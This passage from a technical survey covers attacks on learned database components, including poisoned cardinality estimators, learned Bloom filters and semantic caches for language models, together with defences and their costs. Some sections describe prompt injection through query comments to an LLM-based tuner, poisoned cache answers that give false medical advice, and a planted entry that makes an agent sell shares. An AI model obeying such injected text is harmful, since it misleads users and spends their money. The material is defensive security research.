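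The attacker also has to run far more than 450 queries. Every time PACE adjusts the generator, it needs the true counts for a new batch of hostile queries, which it can get only by running them on the database. On STATS, this training took about an hour. Some of these preparatory queries could enter the estimator's training data too early or attract an administrator's attention.

How the estimator updates itself matters even more. The 450 hostile queries equal about 5% of the original training set, but in Zhang and colleagues' formulas the estimator updates on those queries alone. In a busy database, the same update would probably include thousands of other users' queries, which would make the estimates more accurate again. An attack would work best on a quiet database or at a quiet time of day.

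Another experiment suggests that ordinary queries can repair the damage. They alternated five rounds of normal training with five attacks. After the first round, each attack raised the error by an average of 22.4 times, but the increases did not accumulate, so the normal training must have undone most of the harm. The attacker would have to keep attacking, and an operator who noticed the slowdown could retrain the estimator on older queries.

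The main risk a query-driven estimator adds is that the damage continues after the attack stops. A classic estimator would not learn from the hostile queries, so although the employee could still overload the database with huge joins, the slowdown would end once an administrator intervened. A poisoned estimator keeps slowing other people's queries until it has learned from enough normal ones.

### Changing the data instead

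Li and colleagues designed an attack that works on query-driven, data-driven and hybrid estimators. It exploits the delay between training an estimator and using it, because changes to the data during that time leave the estimator out of date.

Some rows affect the estimator's accuracy far more than others. Suppose a query joins customers with their orders, and three customers have 5, 90 and 2,000 orders, so the query returns 2,095 rows. An estimator trained before the customer with 5 orders was added predicts 2,090 rows, which is nearly right, but one trained before the customer with 2,000 orders was added predicts 95, which is 22 times too low.

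The attacker doesn't know what type of estimator the database uses and doesn't need to, because a good estimator of any type gives nearly the true count for the data it learned from. Li and colleagues therefore replace the unknown estimator with an imaginary one that returns the exact count for the old data, and choose the changes that make those counts as wrong as possible for the new data.

The algorithm is greedy. For each row in one table, it calculates how much the total Q-error over a set of queries would rise if the old data had lacked that row or contained an extra copy of it. It picks the most damaging change, then repeats the process until it reaches a set number of changes. Planning changes to a fifth of a table in STATS took about a minute.

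In a real attack, the missing rows would be rows the attacker adds after the estimator is trained, and the extra copies would be rows the attacker deletes. Added rows cause underestimates, which lead to slow loop joins, so an attacker who can only insert rows could still carry out the more harmful half of the attack.

### Why finding the best attack is hard

Li and colleagues proved that finding the most damaging set of changes is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

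The proof builds a case in which each query depends on exactly two rows, and each of those rows contributes 1,000 results. If the old data lacks one of the two rows, the estimate is half the true count, a Q-error of about 2. If it lacks both, the estimate is zero and the Q-error is about 2,000, because Li and colleagues add 1 to both the estimate and the true count to avoid dividing by zero. The attacker therefore wants the group of rows that contains both rows of as many queries as possible. If each row is a point and each query is a line between two points, the task is to find the group of points with the most lines inside it, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

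This gives an operator little protection, because an attacker only needs a good set of changes, not the best one. Li and colleagues also proved that their greedy algorithm always achieves at least some fraction of the best result when the attacker can only remove rows from the old data, but that fraction depends on the data and can be tiny. In the case with 1,000 results per row, the first missing row raises a query's Q-error by about 1 and the second by about 2,000, so the algorithm is guaranteed to achieve only about 0.05% of the best result. The experiments are much better evidence than this guarantee that the attack works.

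### How much did changed data slow queries?

Li and colleagues tested six estimators on 70 queries over IMDB and 146 over STATS, and ran PACE for comparison. The table shows how many times longer the queries took after each attack.

| Estimator | Learns from | IMDB, PACE | IMDB, changed data | STATS, PACE | STATS, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWNN | Queries | 1.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
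| MSCN | Queries | 1.6 | 15.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| NeuroCard | Data | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| FactorJoin | Data | 1.0 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| ALECE | Both | 2.6 | 20.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| RobustMSCN | Both | 1.4 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

As expected, PACE had no effect on the two data-driven estimators. It also did much less harm to the others than in its designers' tests, where queries that relied on MSCN took 8.8 times as long on IMDB and 7.9 times as long on STATS. The gap may be due to the two studies' different test queries and training sets, and it suggests that PACE's effect depends heavily on the workload.

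Li and colleagues report in their abstract that the attacker changed only 0.8% of the data, measured against all the rows in the IMDB database. The attacker made about 500,000 changes, all in the table of film titles, equivalent to a fifth of that table. In most databases, an administrator would notice if a fifth of a central table changed between two training runs.

Smaller changes did much less harm. Li and colleagues varied the number of changes to one table in STATS, using the imaginary estimator that returns exact counts for the old data:

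| Changes, as a share of the table | Total time for the queries |
|---|---|
| 1.25% | 8.1 hours |
| 2.5% | 8.6 hours |
| 5% | 14.3 hours |
| 10% | 39.7 hours |
| 20% | 47.9 hours |

Before any attack, the queries took 5.9 to 8.8 hours with the six learned estimators. Changes of up to 2.5% therefore left the total time within the normal range, even though the attacker chose the most damaging rows.

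The attacker also needs the full results of the queries they want to slow down, to see how many results each row contributes. Someone with that access and permission to change hundreds of thousands of rows could do more direct damage, for example by deleting or falsifying records. Many databases would also block part of the attack, because they reject orders that refer to a customer who doesn't exist yet. The attacker would then have to add both the third customer and that customer's 2,000 orders.

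### Is outdated data a problem of machine learning?

The imaginary estimator uses no machine learning and gives perfect answers for the old data, yet after the attack on IMDB, half of its estimates had a Q-error of about 150,000 or more. The attack therefore exploits outdated information, and classic estimators also rely on summary counts that go out of date.

A classic estimator might do better or worse than a learned one under this attack. Its summary counts are less detailed, so a missing row might change its estimates less. It is also quick to update, while a neural network can take much longer to retrain, which gives an attacker more time. By default, PostgreSQL recalculates its summary counts after about a tenth of a table has changed, which would be halfway through an attack that changes a fifth of it. A fair comparison would therefore let each estimator update on its normal schedule.

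The results for RobustMSCN suggest that up-to-date information helps. This estimator received PostgreSQL's estimates and samples from the current data along with each query, and it was among the least affected on both databases. Its queries still took 6.3 times as long on IMDB, so the current information did not fully make up for outdated training.

Li and colleagues also tested a defence that combines all six estimators. A small extra network gives each estimate a weight and adds up the weighted estimates. After an attack, the combined estimate was about as accurate as the best single estimator. This helps an operator who can't know in advance which estimator will be most accurate, although the database has to train and run six models instead of one.

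### Misleading an index advisor

An index advisor has to recommend only the few indexes that help most, because each one takes up space and slows insertions. A classic advisor uses the optimizer's cost formulas to estimate how much each possible index would help a list of recent queries, then picks the best set. A learned advisor uses a model fitted to earlier workloads, so it doesn't have to compare every combination of indexes. Li and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2024) on poisoning learned advisors that keep updating themselves.

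Hostile queries can mislead a classic advisor too. Suppose a database has room for one more index. Users search the customer column 1,000 times a day, and on Monday an attacker searches a column of fax numbers 1,500 times. A classic advisor that looks only at the previous day's queries would recommend an index on fax numbers on Tuesday. If the attacker stops after Monday, the advisor would recommend an index on the customer column again on Wednesday, because it keeps nothing from Monday.

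A learned advisor that updates on an attacker's queries could keep favouring the wrong column after those queries have dropped out of the recent workload. The attacker might also need fewer queries, if a few well-chosen ones shift the model as much as PACE's queries shift an estimator. The added risk over a classic advisor is how much longer the bad recommendation lasts and how many fewer queries the attacker needs. An experiment could measure both by sending the same hostile queries to a learned and a classic advisor, then continuing with normal queries until each one recovers.

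An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and alter only the workload it is given, for example by adding queries unlike any in its training data. These queries are adversarial inputs, and their effect should end when they leave the workload.

### Tuners that read text

A tuner or advisor built on a large language model could be open to another kind of attack, because such a model can follow instructions in the text it reads. If it reads the full text of recent queries before recommending settings, a user could add a query comment containing an instruction to reduce the database's memory. The database ignores comments, and a classic tuner that only measures speed doesn't read them.

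An attacker would need only permission to run queries, and one query might be enough. An operator could block instructions hidden in comments by removing the comments before the model reads the queries, but instructions could also appear in the values a query searches for, in table names or in error messages. Limiting the tuner to a safe range for each setting would reduce the damage wherever the instruction came from.

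## What are the risks of learned filters and learned caches?

Some filters and caches have no later step to correct a mistake, so an error can block a harmless web page or give someone a false answer. A misled optimizer, by contrast, slows a database down, but the database still returns the right rows. Researchers have deliberately made learned filters raise false alarms. They have also planted wrong answers in caches for language models, and in most of their tests the caches returned those answers to other users.

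### Where false positives come from

A Bloom filter hashes each stored key several times and sets the bits at the resulting positions in its array to 1. It reports a key as present only if all the bits at that key's positions are 1.

Suppose the filter has a 12-bit array and uses two hash functions. Storing one web address sets bits 2 and 7, and storing another sets bits 4 and 9. A third address that hashes to bits 4 and 7 then looks present even though nobody stored it, which is a false positive. The filter never misses a stored address, because no bit goes back to 0.

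With *m* bits, *n* keys and *k* hashes, the false-positive rate is about

(1 − e<sup>−*kn*/*m*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>

A Bloom filter's false positive rate is lowest when the number of hash functions, *k*, is about 0.69 × *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of bits in the filter and *n* is the number of items stored. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) gives the example of 1.7 million web addresses in 2 megabytes, which is about 9.4 bits per address and gives a false positive rate of 1.1%.

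A learned filter checks its backup Bloom filter only for keys that its classifier rejects, so a false positive can come from either part.

### How an attacker finds false positives

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 0.5% of ordinary queries for absent keys, and the backup filter wrongly accepts 0.5% of the rest. An attacker then finds a kind of input that the classifier accepts 90% of the time.

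| Who sends the queries | Wrongly accepted by the classifier | Total false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| The attacker | 90% | 90.1% |
| 80% ordinary users, 20% the attacker | 18.4% | 18.8% |

If each false positive causes a disk read, 10,000 queries for absent keys now cause about 1,880 unnecessary reads instead of 100.

In a classic filter, similar inputs have unrelated hashes, so finding one false positive doesn't help an attacker who can't predict the hashes find another. But the classifier in a learned filter tends to give similar inputs similar scores. Reviriego and colleagues (2021) exploited this in a learned filter for malicious web addresses. As Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe it, the black-box attacker tries addresses until the filter reports one as present, then changes a small part of it to produce more false positives. The white-box attacker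 knows the classifier and can choose better changes, such as removing the "s" from "https" in a harmless address.

This attack can only make the filter treat unlisted addresses as listed. It can't get a listed malicious address past the filter. The harm therefore depends on what the list is for. If the filter holds approved email senders, for example, a false positive lets spam through.

In a database, false positives waste time. Almashaqbeh and colleagues cite attacks that slowed lookups by up to eight times in RocksDB and two times in LevelDB, two widely used storage programs. Both use classic Bloom filters, so this risk exists even without learned filters. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) suggests that learned filters could make such programs faster, but leaves testing them to future work.

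### Timing and poisoning

A learned filter responds faster when its classifier accepts a key than when it must also check the backup filter. Farwah, Singh and Tan (2024) studied this time difference as a side channel. In principle, an attacker can use it to tell which part of the filter gave each answer. If a "present" comes back quickly, the classifier accepted the input, which makes that input a good one to alter. A slow "present" is stronger evidence that someone stored the key, because it comes from the backup filter, which rarely raises false alarms. In a classic filter, every "present" takes the same number of checks.

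Dong and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning attacks on learned filters. For a rough estimate of the risk, suppose a learned filter holds a million keys. The classifier recognises half of them, and the backup filter has 5.5 million bits for the other half. An attacker adds 100,000 keys that the classifier doesn't recognise, and the operator rebuilds the filter with the same amount of memory. The total false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. The same attack would raise a classic filter's rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, so machine learning adds little risk in this example.

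The result is worse if the hostile keys also make the classifier less accurate. If it recognises only a quarter of the legitimate keys, the backup filter has to hold 850,000 keys, and the total false-positive rate rises to about 5%.

### Filters with secret keys

*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) proposes protecting a classic Bloom filter by scrambling every key with a secret permutation before storing or checking it, so an attacker can't predict which bits a key will use. With a typical 128-bit secret, this takes 16 more bytes of memory, and the filter is essentially as fast as an unprotected one.

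An input that fools a learned filter's classifier never reaches the backup filter, so scrambling the keys in the backup filter alone would not protect the learned filter. In PRP-LBF, a design by Almashaqbeh and colleagues, the classifier therefore only selects which of two Bloom filters will check a query. One filter holds the stored keys that the classifier recognises, the other holds those it misses, and each has its own secret. An attacker who fools the classifier can send a query to the other filter, but still has to get past that filter without knowing its secret.

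They prove that if each filter has a false-positive rate of at most ε, the chance that a new query chosen by the attacker gives a false positive has almost exactly the same limit. This holds even if the attacker chooses the stored keys, knows the classifier and can see the filters' bits. It also holds if the attacker has poisoned the training data, because the proof doesn't rely on the classifier being accurate. The proof does require that the attacker doesn't know the secrets and that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography also assumes they exist.

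The proof covers only filters that gain no keys after they are built, and only queries the attacker hasn't tried before. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 inputs has a 63% chance of finding a false positive, and can then repeat that input as often as they like. The same is true of a classic filter with a secret.

The second filter also takes up memory, which reduces the advantage of a learned filter. Almashaqbeh and colleagues modelled the example of 1.7 million addresses in 2 megabytes, with 1 megabyte for the classifier and 0.5 for each of the two filters. They report that this design gives fewer false positives than a classic filter with a secret, as long as attackers send less than half of the queries.

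That threshold is hard to reproduce from their settings. If each filter holds half of the addresses, the formula above gives each a false-positive rate of about 10%. An attacker who sent half of the queries would cause false positives on about 5% of all queries, compared with 1.1% for the classic filter. Dividing the addresses unevenly wouldn't help, because it would lower one filter's false-positive rate and raise the other's. The learned design probably keeps its advantage only when hostile queries are rare.

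They also tested their designs on about 650,000 real web addresses, a third of them malicious. The learned filters usually had fewer false positives than classic filters using the same amount of memory, although the gap closed when memory was plentiful. The test did not include an attacker, so the evidence that the designs resist attacks comes from the proofs.

Their second design, Cuckoo-LBF, stores short fingerprints of keys in tables instead of setting bits. It meets a stricter definition of security, in which the attacker can wait and guess only when confident of success. But the version they tested leaves out any key that doesn't fit after 5,000 attempts to make room. The filter could then miss a key that belongs in it, which is worse than a false alarm when the keys are malicious addresses.

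### Learned sketches

A frequency sketch estimates how often each item has appeared in a stream, for example how many packets each computer has sent over a network. It saves memory by letting many items share a counter. A learned sketch uses a model to predict which items will be common and gives each of them its own counter, so they don't inflate the counts of rare items.

An attacker can look for an item that the model predicts will be rare and then send it a million times. If that item shares its counters with a computer that has sent 50 packets, the sketch reports about 1,000,050 for both. The program using the sketch has no exact count to check against, and might block the wrong computer. Classic sketches have the same weakness if an attacker can predict which items share counters. A learned sketch adds the risk that the attacker can cause the model to make wrong predictions. Jing and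 colleagues (2022) published an attack on learned sketches.

### Caches that predict what to keep

A learned cache can use its predictions in an eviction policy, which decides what to remove when the cache is full, or in an admission policy, which decides whether to store a new item. A wrong prediction only makes a read slower, but the slowdown can be large. If a read takes 0.1 milliseconds from the cache and 10 milliseconds from disk, and the cache normally handles 90% of reads, the average read takes 1.09 milliseconds. If an attacker makes the cache keep the wrong items, so that it handles only 60% of reads, the average rises to 4.06 milliseconds.

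Classic caches are vulnerable too. If a cache has 1,000 slots and evicts the item that has gone unused the longest, anyone can replace its entire contents by requesting 1,000 new items. The cache recovers as users request their own items again. As with index advisors, the learned version adds risk if an attacker needs fewer requests or the damage lasts longer.

The same risk could arise in the caches where language model servers keep intermediate results. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Cache Me, Catch You* that these servers are adopting eviction policies that use past requests to estimate how likely each result is to be reused.

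### Caches that answer similar questions

A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. This saves the time and cost of running the model again. A traditional cache reuses an answer only if the two questions are identical.

An embedding model turns each question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The cache finds the stored question whose embedding is closest to the new question's. If their similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the cache returns the stored answer.

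*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that semantic caches are inherently open to attack. A secure hash function changes its output completely when the input changes slightly, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same output. A semantic cache lacks this protection because it is useful only if slightly different questions match.

They also give a lower limit on how often the cache is wrong. If a stored answer is correct for a share *c* of incoming questions, and the cache returns it for a larger share *h*, then at least 1 − *c*/*h* of those responses are wrong. For example, if the answer is correct for 2% of questions and the cache returns it for 3%, at least a third of those responses are wrong. These mistakes happen even without an attacker, and an attacker can cause many more.

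### Planting a wrong answer

The simplest attack needs only an ordinary account. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, give the example of a parent who asks whether a child can take aspirin. Before the parent asks, the attacker submits the same question followed by text that leads the model to say that a low dose is safe. The cache stores this answer with the attacker's version of the question. The parent's question is similar enough to that version that the cache returns the false answer.

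The similarity test creates the risk. An exact-match cache would block this attack, because the extra text makes the two questions different. Without that text, the attacker would get the model's normal answer and have nothing harmful to plant.

The attacker writes the whole prompt, so they don't need a trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. They can ask for the text they want or include a made-up news report, then ask the plain question to check that the false answer comes back.

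If the cache already holds a genuine answer to the question, it may return that instead of the attacker's false one. In GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache that holds 1,000 answers by default, the attacker can push the genuine answer out by asking many unrelated questions. The cloud services were set to delete answers after ten seconds, so there the attacker only has to wait. But the false answer is removed in the same way, so the attacker has to keep planting it. Wu, Wang and colleagues simulated 500 users who together sent about two requests per second. At that rate, new answers would replace all of GPTCache's stored answers in about nine minutes.

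Other users can get the false answer even if they word the question differently from the attacker. In a test of 20 poisoned questions, each reworded 20 ways by a language model, an average of 95.7% of the rewordings also returned the false answer. This fell to 70% when the attacker knew the embedding model and tuned the prompt to one particular wording.

### Making unrelated questions match

In the aspirin example, anyone who read the attacker's prompt would see what it was about. Zhang and colleagues designed CacheAttack, in which the attacker's prompt has a different meaning from the victim's question. The attacker adds a short string of words to the prompt to move its embedding close to the question's.

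The attacker finds these words with a public embedding model that stands in for the hidden one. A search changes the words in up to 1,000 steps to make the two embeddings more alike while keeping the text fairly natural. The attacker tests each result on a local copy of the cache and sends only the promising ones to the real service. If the service then responds quickly to the victim's question, the cache has matched the question with the planted prompt.

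The next table compares the two attacks. For the first, it shows how often the victim's question returned the planted answer. That rate varied with how the attacker wrote the prompt. For CacheAttack, it shows how often the question matched the planted prompt. The lower figure in each range is for the version that tests on a local copy first.

| Cache | Target question plus extra text | CacheAttack |
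|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 78–94% | 83–87% |
| Amazon's AWS | 76–87% | 78–81% |
| Microsoft's Azure | 85–91% | 87–88% |
| Alibaba | 77–93% | Not tested |

Keeping the embedding model secret gives limited protection, since the attackers targeted the cloud services without knowing their models. The protection depends on which model the attacker practises on. In tests with four public embedding models, CacheAttack matched 92% to 94% of questions when the attacker used the same model as the target, and 50% to 87% when they used a different one.

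Many assistants look up relevant documents and add them to the question before checking the cache, which can make different questions look alike even without an attacker. If two 15-word questions about a shop's returns policy each come with the same 1,500 words of documents, about 99% of the text is identical, so the cache may treat the questions as the same even if their meanings differ. Wu, Ying and colleagues use this to extend their attack on GPTCache, which returned poisoned answers 75% of the time at a threshold of 0.8. Each successful attack cost much less than a dollar.

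### When the stored answer is an action

A wrong answer can do more damage when a program acts on it. An AI agent uses a language model to choose and run tools, such as a web search or a trading program, and may reuse stored choices to save time.

Zhang and colleagues planted a cache entry containing a command that reads a file of user accounts, then gave an agent ordinary tasks from a standard test. The cache returned the planted entry in 90.6% of cases. The agent chose the right tool in 8.7% of tasks, down from 93.2%.

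The researchers also built a financial agent that could place orders. The attacker planted an answer in the cache containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a victim later asked about market news, the cache returned the planted answer, and the agent placed the order from the victim's account. This was a single demonstration on the researchers' own system, and an agent that asks for confirmation before trading would have stopped the attack.

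### Learning what other people asked

A semantic cache can also reveal other people's questions through its response times. According to *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), a stored answer comes back within milliseconds, while running the model can take several seconds. A one-second gap is about 20 million times as large as the one in the PGM-index experiment, so an attacker can easily detect it over the internet. *InputSnatch* (2024) also found clearly different response times for stored and new answers in GPTCache.

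Suppose an attacker wants to know which illness a colleague asked a shared assistant about. The attacker asks how to treat each of ten illnesses and looks for the one that gets an instant answer. In *Mirage* (2026), attacks that tested a set of candidates this way found the right one 96% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

An exact-match cache also leaks information through timing, but the attacker must guess a colleague's exact words. A semantic cache also matches similar wording, which makes guessing much easier. But the attacker's own questions enter the cache too and can cause misleading fast answers later. A fast answer also doesn't reveal who asked the question, so the attack works best when few people share the cache.

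*Mirage* proposes a defence that looks for bursts of questions that differ only in a name or other detail, and hides the time difference for them. In its tests, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate to chance and delayed no ordinary questions. An attacker who spread the guesses over several accounts and a longer time might avoid detection, although the stored answer could expire before they finished.

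### Defending a semantic cache

Wu, Wang and colleagues found that raising the similarity threshold stopped their planted answers only once the threshold passed 0.95. A cache that strict would reuse few answers, because ordinary rewordings of a question would often fail to match.

Zhang and colleagues tried adding a secret string to every question before calculating its embedding, much as the protected Bloom filters scramble their keys. This worked far less well than it does for Bloom filters, because a secret permutation destroys the similarity between inputs that a semantic cache has to preserve. The best version lowered the share of matched questions by 21 percentage points, which left it above 60%.

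Filters that look for suspicious prompts also make many errors. One common test flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. When the test was set to catch nearly every poisoned prompt, only 22% of the prompts it flagged were poisoned. Classifiers trained to detect attacks caught at least 95% of prompts that told the model to ignore its instructions, but at most about a third of attacks written in ordinary language.

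Wu, Wang and colleagues had more success checking whether the stored answer fits the new question. For prompts that simply asked for the false text, the check caught 84% of poisoned answers in the black-box setting, and 92% of the answers it flagged were poisoned. It works best on factual questions. If someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, an answer that promotes an obscure brand still looks reasonable.

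*LaCache* (2026) reports that its defence blocked every attack that used instruction-overriding prompts and added almost no delay. Existing classifiers detect that kind of prompt well, so blocking prompts written in ordinary language would be stronger evidence for the defence.

Giving each user a separate cache stops users from planting answers for each other or using response times to infer what others have asked. But it also removes much of the cache's benefit, because one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly. An operator could compromise by sharing answers to general questions but keeping separate caches for private conversations and for agents that can spend money or run commands.

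## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The defences with the strongest proofs each solve only part of the problem. A worst-case bound on lookup time can stop an attacker from making lookups very slow, and differential privacy limits leaks, but neither protects against the other threat. Outlier filters and rate limits are easier to add, but some published attacks would get past them. Researchers have measured few of the overheads these defences add.

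### Falling back on a classic structure

An operator can keep a classic data structure as a fallback for when the model is wrong. The theory of algorithms with predictions has two measures of how well this works. Consistency is how well the algorithm performs when the predictions are correct, and robustness is how well it performs when an attacker chooses them.

Zeynali, Kamali and Hajiesmaili (2024), in *Robust Learning-Augmented Dictionaries*, apply this theory to dictionaries, which are structures for storing and finding keys. They predict how often users will request each key, whereas a learned index predicts where the key lies. Their simplest design uses two search trees. One puts the keys with the highest predicted frequencies near the top, and the other is an ordinary balanced tree. The dictionary searches both at once and stops when either finds the key. Suppose a lookup in the balanced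 tree takes 10 comparisons:

| Prediction | Comparisons needed in the predicted tree | Comparisons needed in the balanced tree | Total before the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, for a popular key | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Badly wrong | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

The total work is never more than twice that of the faster search. But the dictionary needs memory for both trees, and users can't insert or delete keys with this design.

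RobustSL is a skip list, which is a stack of sorted lists. The bottom list holds every key, and each list above it holds some of the keys from the list below. A search starts at the top, moves right until the next key would be too large, then drops down a level. An ordinary skip list copies keys upwards at random. RobustSL also gives popular keys extra copies, so a search reaches them sooner.

RobustSL sorts keys into classes by predicted frequency to decide how many copies each key gets. In a simplified version, one class holds keys predicted to receive between 1/16 and 1/4 of all requests, and the next holds those between 1/256 and 1/16. Predicted frequencies must add up to 1, so the first class can hold at most 16 keys and the second at most 256, even if the predictions are wrong. Searching 16 keys takes about four steps, and searching 256 takes about eight. The number of steps doubles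 from one class to the next, and the last class holds all the keys with very low predicted frequencies, so even a search through every class takes only a fixed multiple of log *n* steps.

Zeynali and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any predictions. When the predictions are correct, the average cost is at most a fixed multiple of the entropy of the requests:

*H* = −Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

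Here *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of requests for key *i*. The entropy is low when a few keys receive most of the requests. No comparison-based structure with a fixed shape can beat it by more than a constant factor.

With the settings used in RobustSL's experiments, its proven upper bound is about 7.5 comparisons per unit of entropy. The main test used 2,000 keys, with the second most popular key receiving a quarter as many requests as the first, the third a ninth as many, and so on. This distribution has an entropy of about 2.4, so the bound is about 18 comparisons per lookup, while a balanced tree never needs more than 11. The evidence that RobustSL is fast therefore comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

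The experiments also provide one of the few measurements of the extra work robustness requires. With perfect predictions, RobustSL needed 24.5% more comparisons than a learned treap, an unprotected search tree that orders keys by predicted popularity. In one test with hostile predictions, the treap's average rose to 788 comparisons. *Learning-Augmented Search Data Structures* (2024) proves similar limits for a learned skip list with an ordinary skip list underneath.

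### What a fallback misses

Keeping a permanent B+-tree beside a learned index would cancel the index's memory advantage. Kraska and colleagues proposed switching to a B+-tree only where the model predicts poorly, which saves memory under normal conditions. An attacker who can trigger the switch removes that saving, although the index stays usable.

Sato and colleagues made the PGM-index up to 120 times larger, despite its worst-case guarantee. They argue that it is vulnerable because it is designed to use as few line segments as possible for its current keys, and they call for designs that also consider robustness when choosing segments. Such an index might be slightly larger at first but grow less when someone adds hostile keys.

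A guarantee also has to cover every resource an attacker can exhaust. After a patch stopped copies of one key from filling ALEX's memory, attackers could still force it to retrain repeatedly. Yang and colleagues conclude that indexes accepting new keys need new designs with worst-case guarantees. For ALEX, those guarantees would have to limit memory use and restructuring as well as lookup time.

Even a complete set of limits would not stop lookup times from leaking information. In the two-tree example, a lookup takes 4 comparisons for one key and 20 for another, and both are within the guarantee. RobustSL finds popular keys faster by design, so someone who can time lookups of a key may be able to estimate how often other users request it. The random copies make lookup time a less accurate guide to popularity, but they don't remove the link, since popular keys always get more copies.

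### Making every lookup take the same time

A database can hide these differences by delaying every answer until a fixed time has passed, but that time must not depend on the data. In the PGM experiment described earlier, lookups took about 240 nanoseconds on one kind of dataset and 194 on the other. If the operator delayed each lookup only to match the slowest lookup in the same index, the two datasets would still give different times.

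Making every lookup as slow as the slowest cancels the benefit of a learned index, which is faster only on average. In that experiment, a fixed lookup time of 250 nanoseconds would hide the difference between the two averages, but lookups would take 35% longer than in the B-tree.

A time that is safe for every possible dataset would be even longer. According to *Femur* (2025), a PGM-index by default allows an error of 64 positions on the bottom level and 4 on the levels above. Any 129 consecutive keys fit on one bottom-level segment, because a flat line through the middle position is off by at most 64. By the same argument, a segment on a higher level covers at least nine segments of the level below.

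An index of 200 million keys therefore has at most about 1.55 million bottom segments and eight levels. Each upper level takes up to four comparisons and the bottom level takes eight, so a lookup takes about 35 comparisons in the worst case. A plain binary search over the same keys takes 28 and needs no index. The index might still be faster because it reads fewer distant parts of memory, but it would lose much of its advantage.

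A learned index may also save memory, and delays don't affect that saving. On the Amazon dataset, the PGM-index took up 4.2 megabytes before any attack, less than a tenth as much as a B+-tree. However, the 800 million keys take up 6.4 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, so the saving is less than 1% of that. For a server that already holds all the keys in memory, the objection is mostly right.

Extra lookup time matters less when size is the main reason for choosing a learned index. *Femur* presents a system for private queries to a public data store. The system uses the PGM-index because a compact index reduces the initial communication. A few hundred extra nanoseconds per lookup would matter little in this system.

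Fixed response times suit short operations with a known maximum duration. They would be impractical for a learned optimizer such as BAO, under which one sample query took between 10.8 and 290 seconds. Delaying that query to 290 seconds every time would remove the reason for using BAO. Fixed response times suit a semantic cache better. If the cache waits a few seconds before returning a stored answer, users lose the speed, but the operator still avoids paying to run the language model again.

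Encrypted databases hide which records they read as well as how long they take. In the design Du and colleagues describe, the protected part of the machine reads the whole dataset and labels every record as a match or not, rewriting the label even when it stays the same. It then reads the whole dataset again to calculate the answer, using dummy reads for the records that don't match. The access pattern therefore doesn't reveal which records matched, but a query for one record takes as much work as a query for all of them.

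Constant timing does not prevent poisoning. It also does not hide other signals, such as memory use and the predictions that BAO adds to the output of EXPLAIN.

### Giving each user a separate model

Schuster and colleagues conclude that any shared learned component leaks something, so the direct remedy is to give each customer their own model, fitted only to their own data. One customer then can't poison another's model or learn from it.

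The overhead of separating customers depends on the component. Giving each customer a separate learned index takes little extra memory, because each index needs at least one line segment but a segment is only a few numbers. Searches within one customer's data may become faster, but searches across all customers can become much slower. With 1,000 customers and 0.65 microseconds per lookup, an administrator looking for one key might have to search every index, which would take 0.65 milliseconds instead of 0.65 microseconds.

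A learned optimizer loses more from being split by customer, because it needs many examples. Suppose 500 customers each run 20 queries a day. A shared BAO that retrains every 100 queries would retrain 100 times a day and replace its 2,000 training records about every five hours. A separate BAO for each customer would first train after five days and take 100 days to collect 2,000 records. Until then, its customer might get worse plans than the ordinary optimizer would choose. The operator would also have to train 500 neural networks.

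Grouping users by privilege level takes fewer resources than keeping a separate model for each user. A hospital could keep one optimizer for its investigators and another for its doctors. Doctors could then no longer use their query times to learn about investigators' queries through the model, but they could still learn about each other's queries.

The hospital could also let the investigators' model learn from the doctors' queries, but not let the doctors' model learn from the investigators' queries. This gives the investigators, the smaller group, more training data without exposing their secrets. But doctors could then poison the investigators' model, so a rule that protects confidentiality can make an attack on availability easier.

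Customers with separate models still share a machine. One customer could insert copies of a key into their own ALEX index until it used up the machine's memory, unless the operator also limited the memory of each index. Shared processor caches and disks would also leak some information between customers.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy, the guarantee provided by the private index described earlier, can also protect a shared model. A training method has guarantee ε if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε means stronger privacy but requires more random noise. This ε is unrelated to the error limit of a PGM-index.

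The definition directly limits membership inference. Whatever the attacker observes can multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability afterwards is at most

*e*<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>)

This is about 73% for ε = 1 and 52% for ε = 0.1. Earlier proofs gave weaker limits. According to Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, one limit was *e*<sup>ε</sup>/2, which exceeds 100% at ε = 1 and so rules out nothing, and a later one was 1 − *e*<sup>−ε</sup>/2, or about 82%. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states the limit for any starting probability:

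| ε | Highest probability after the attack, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% |

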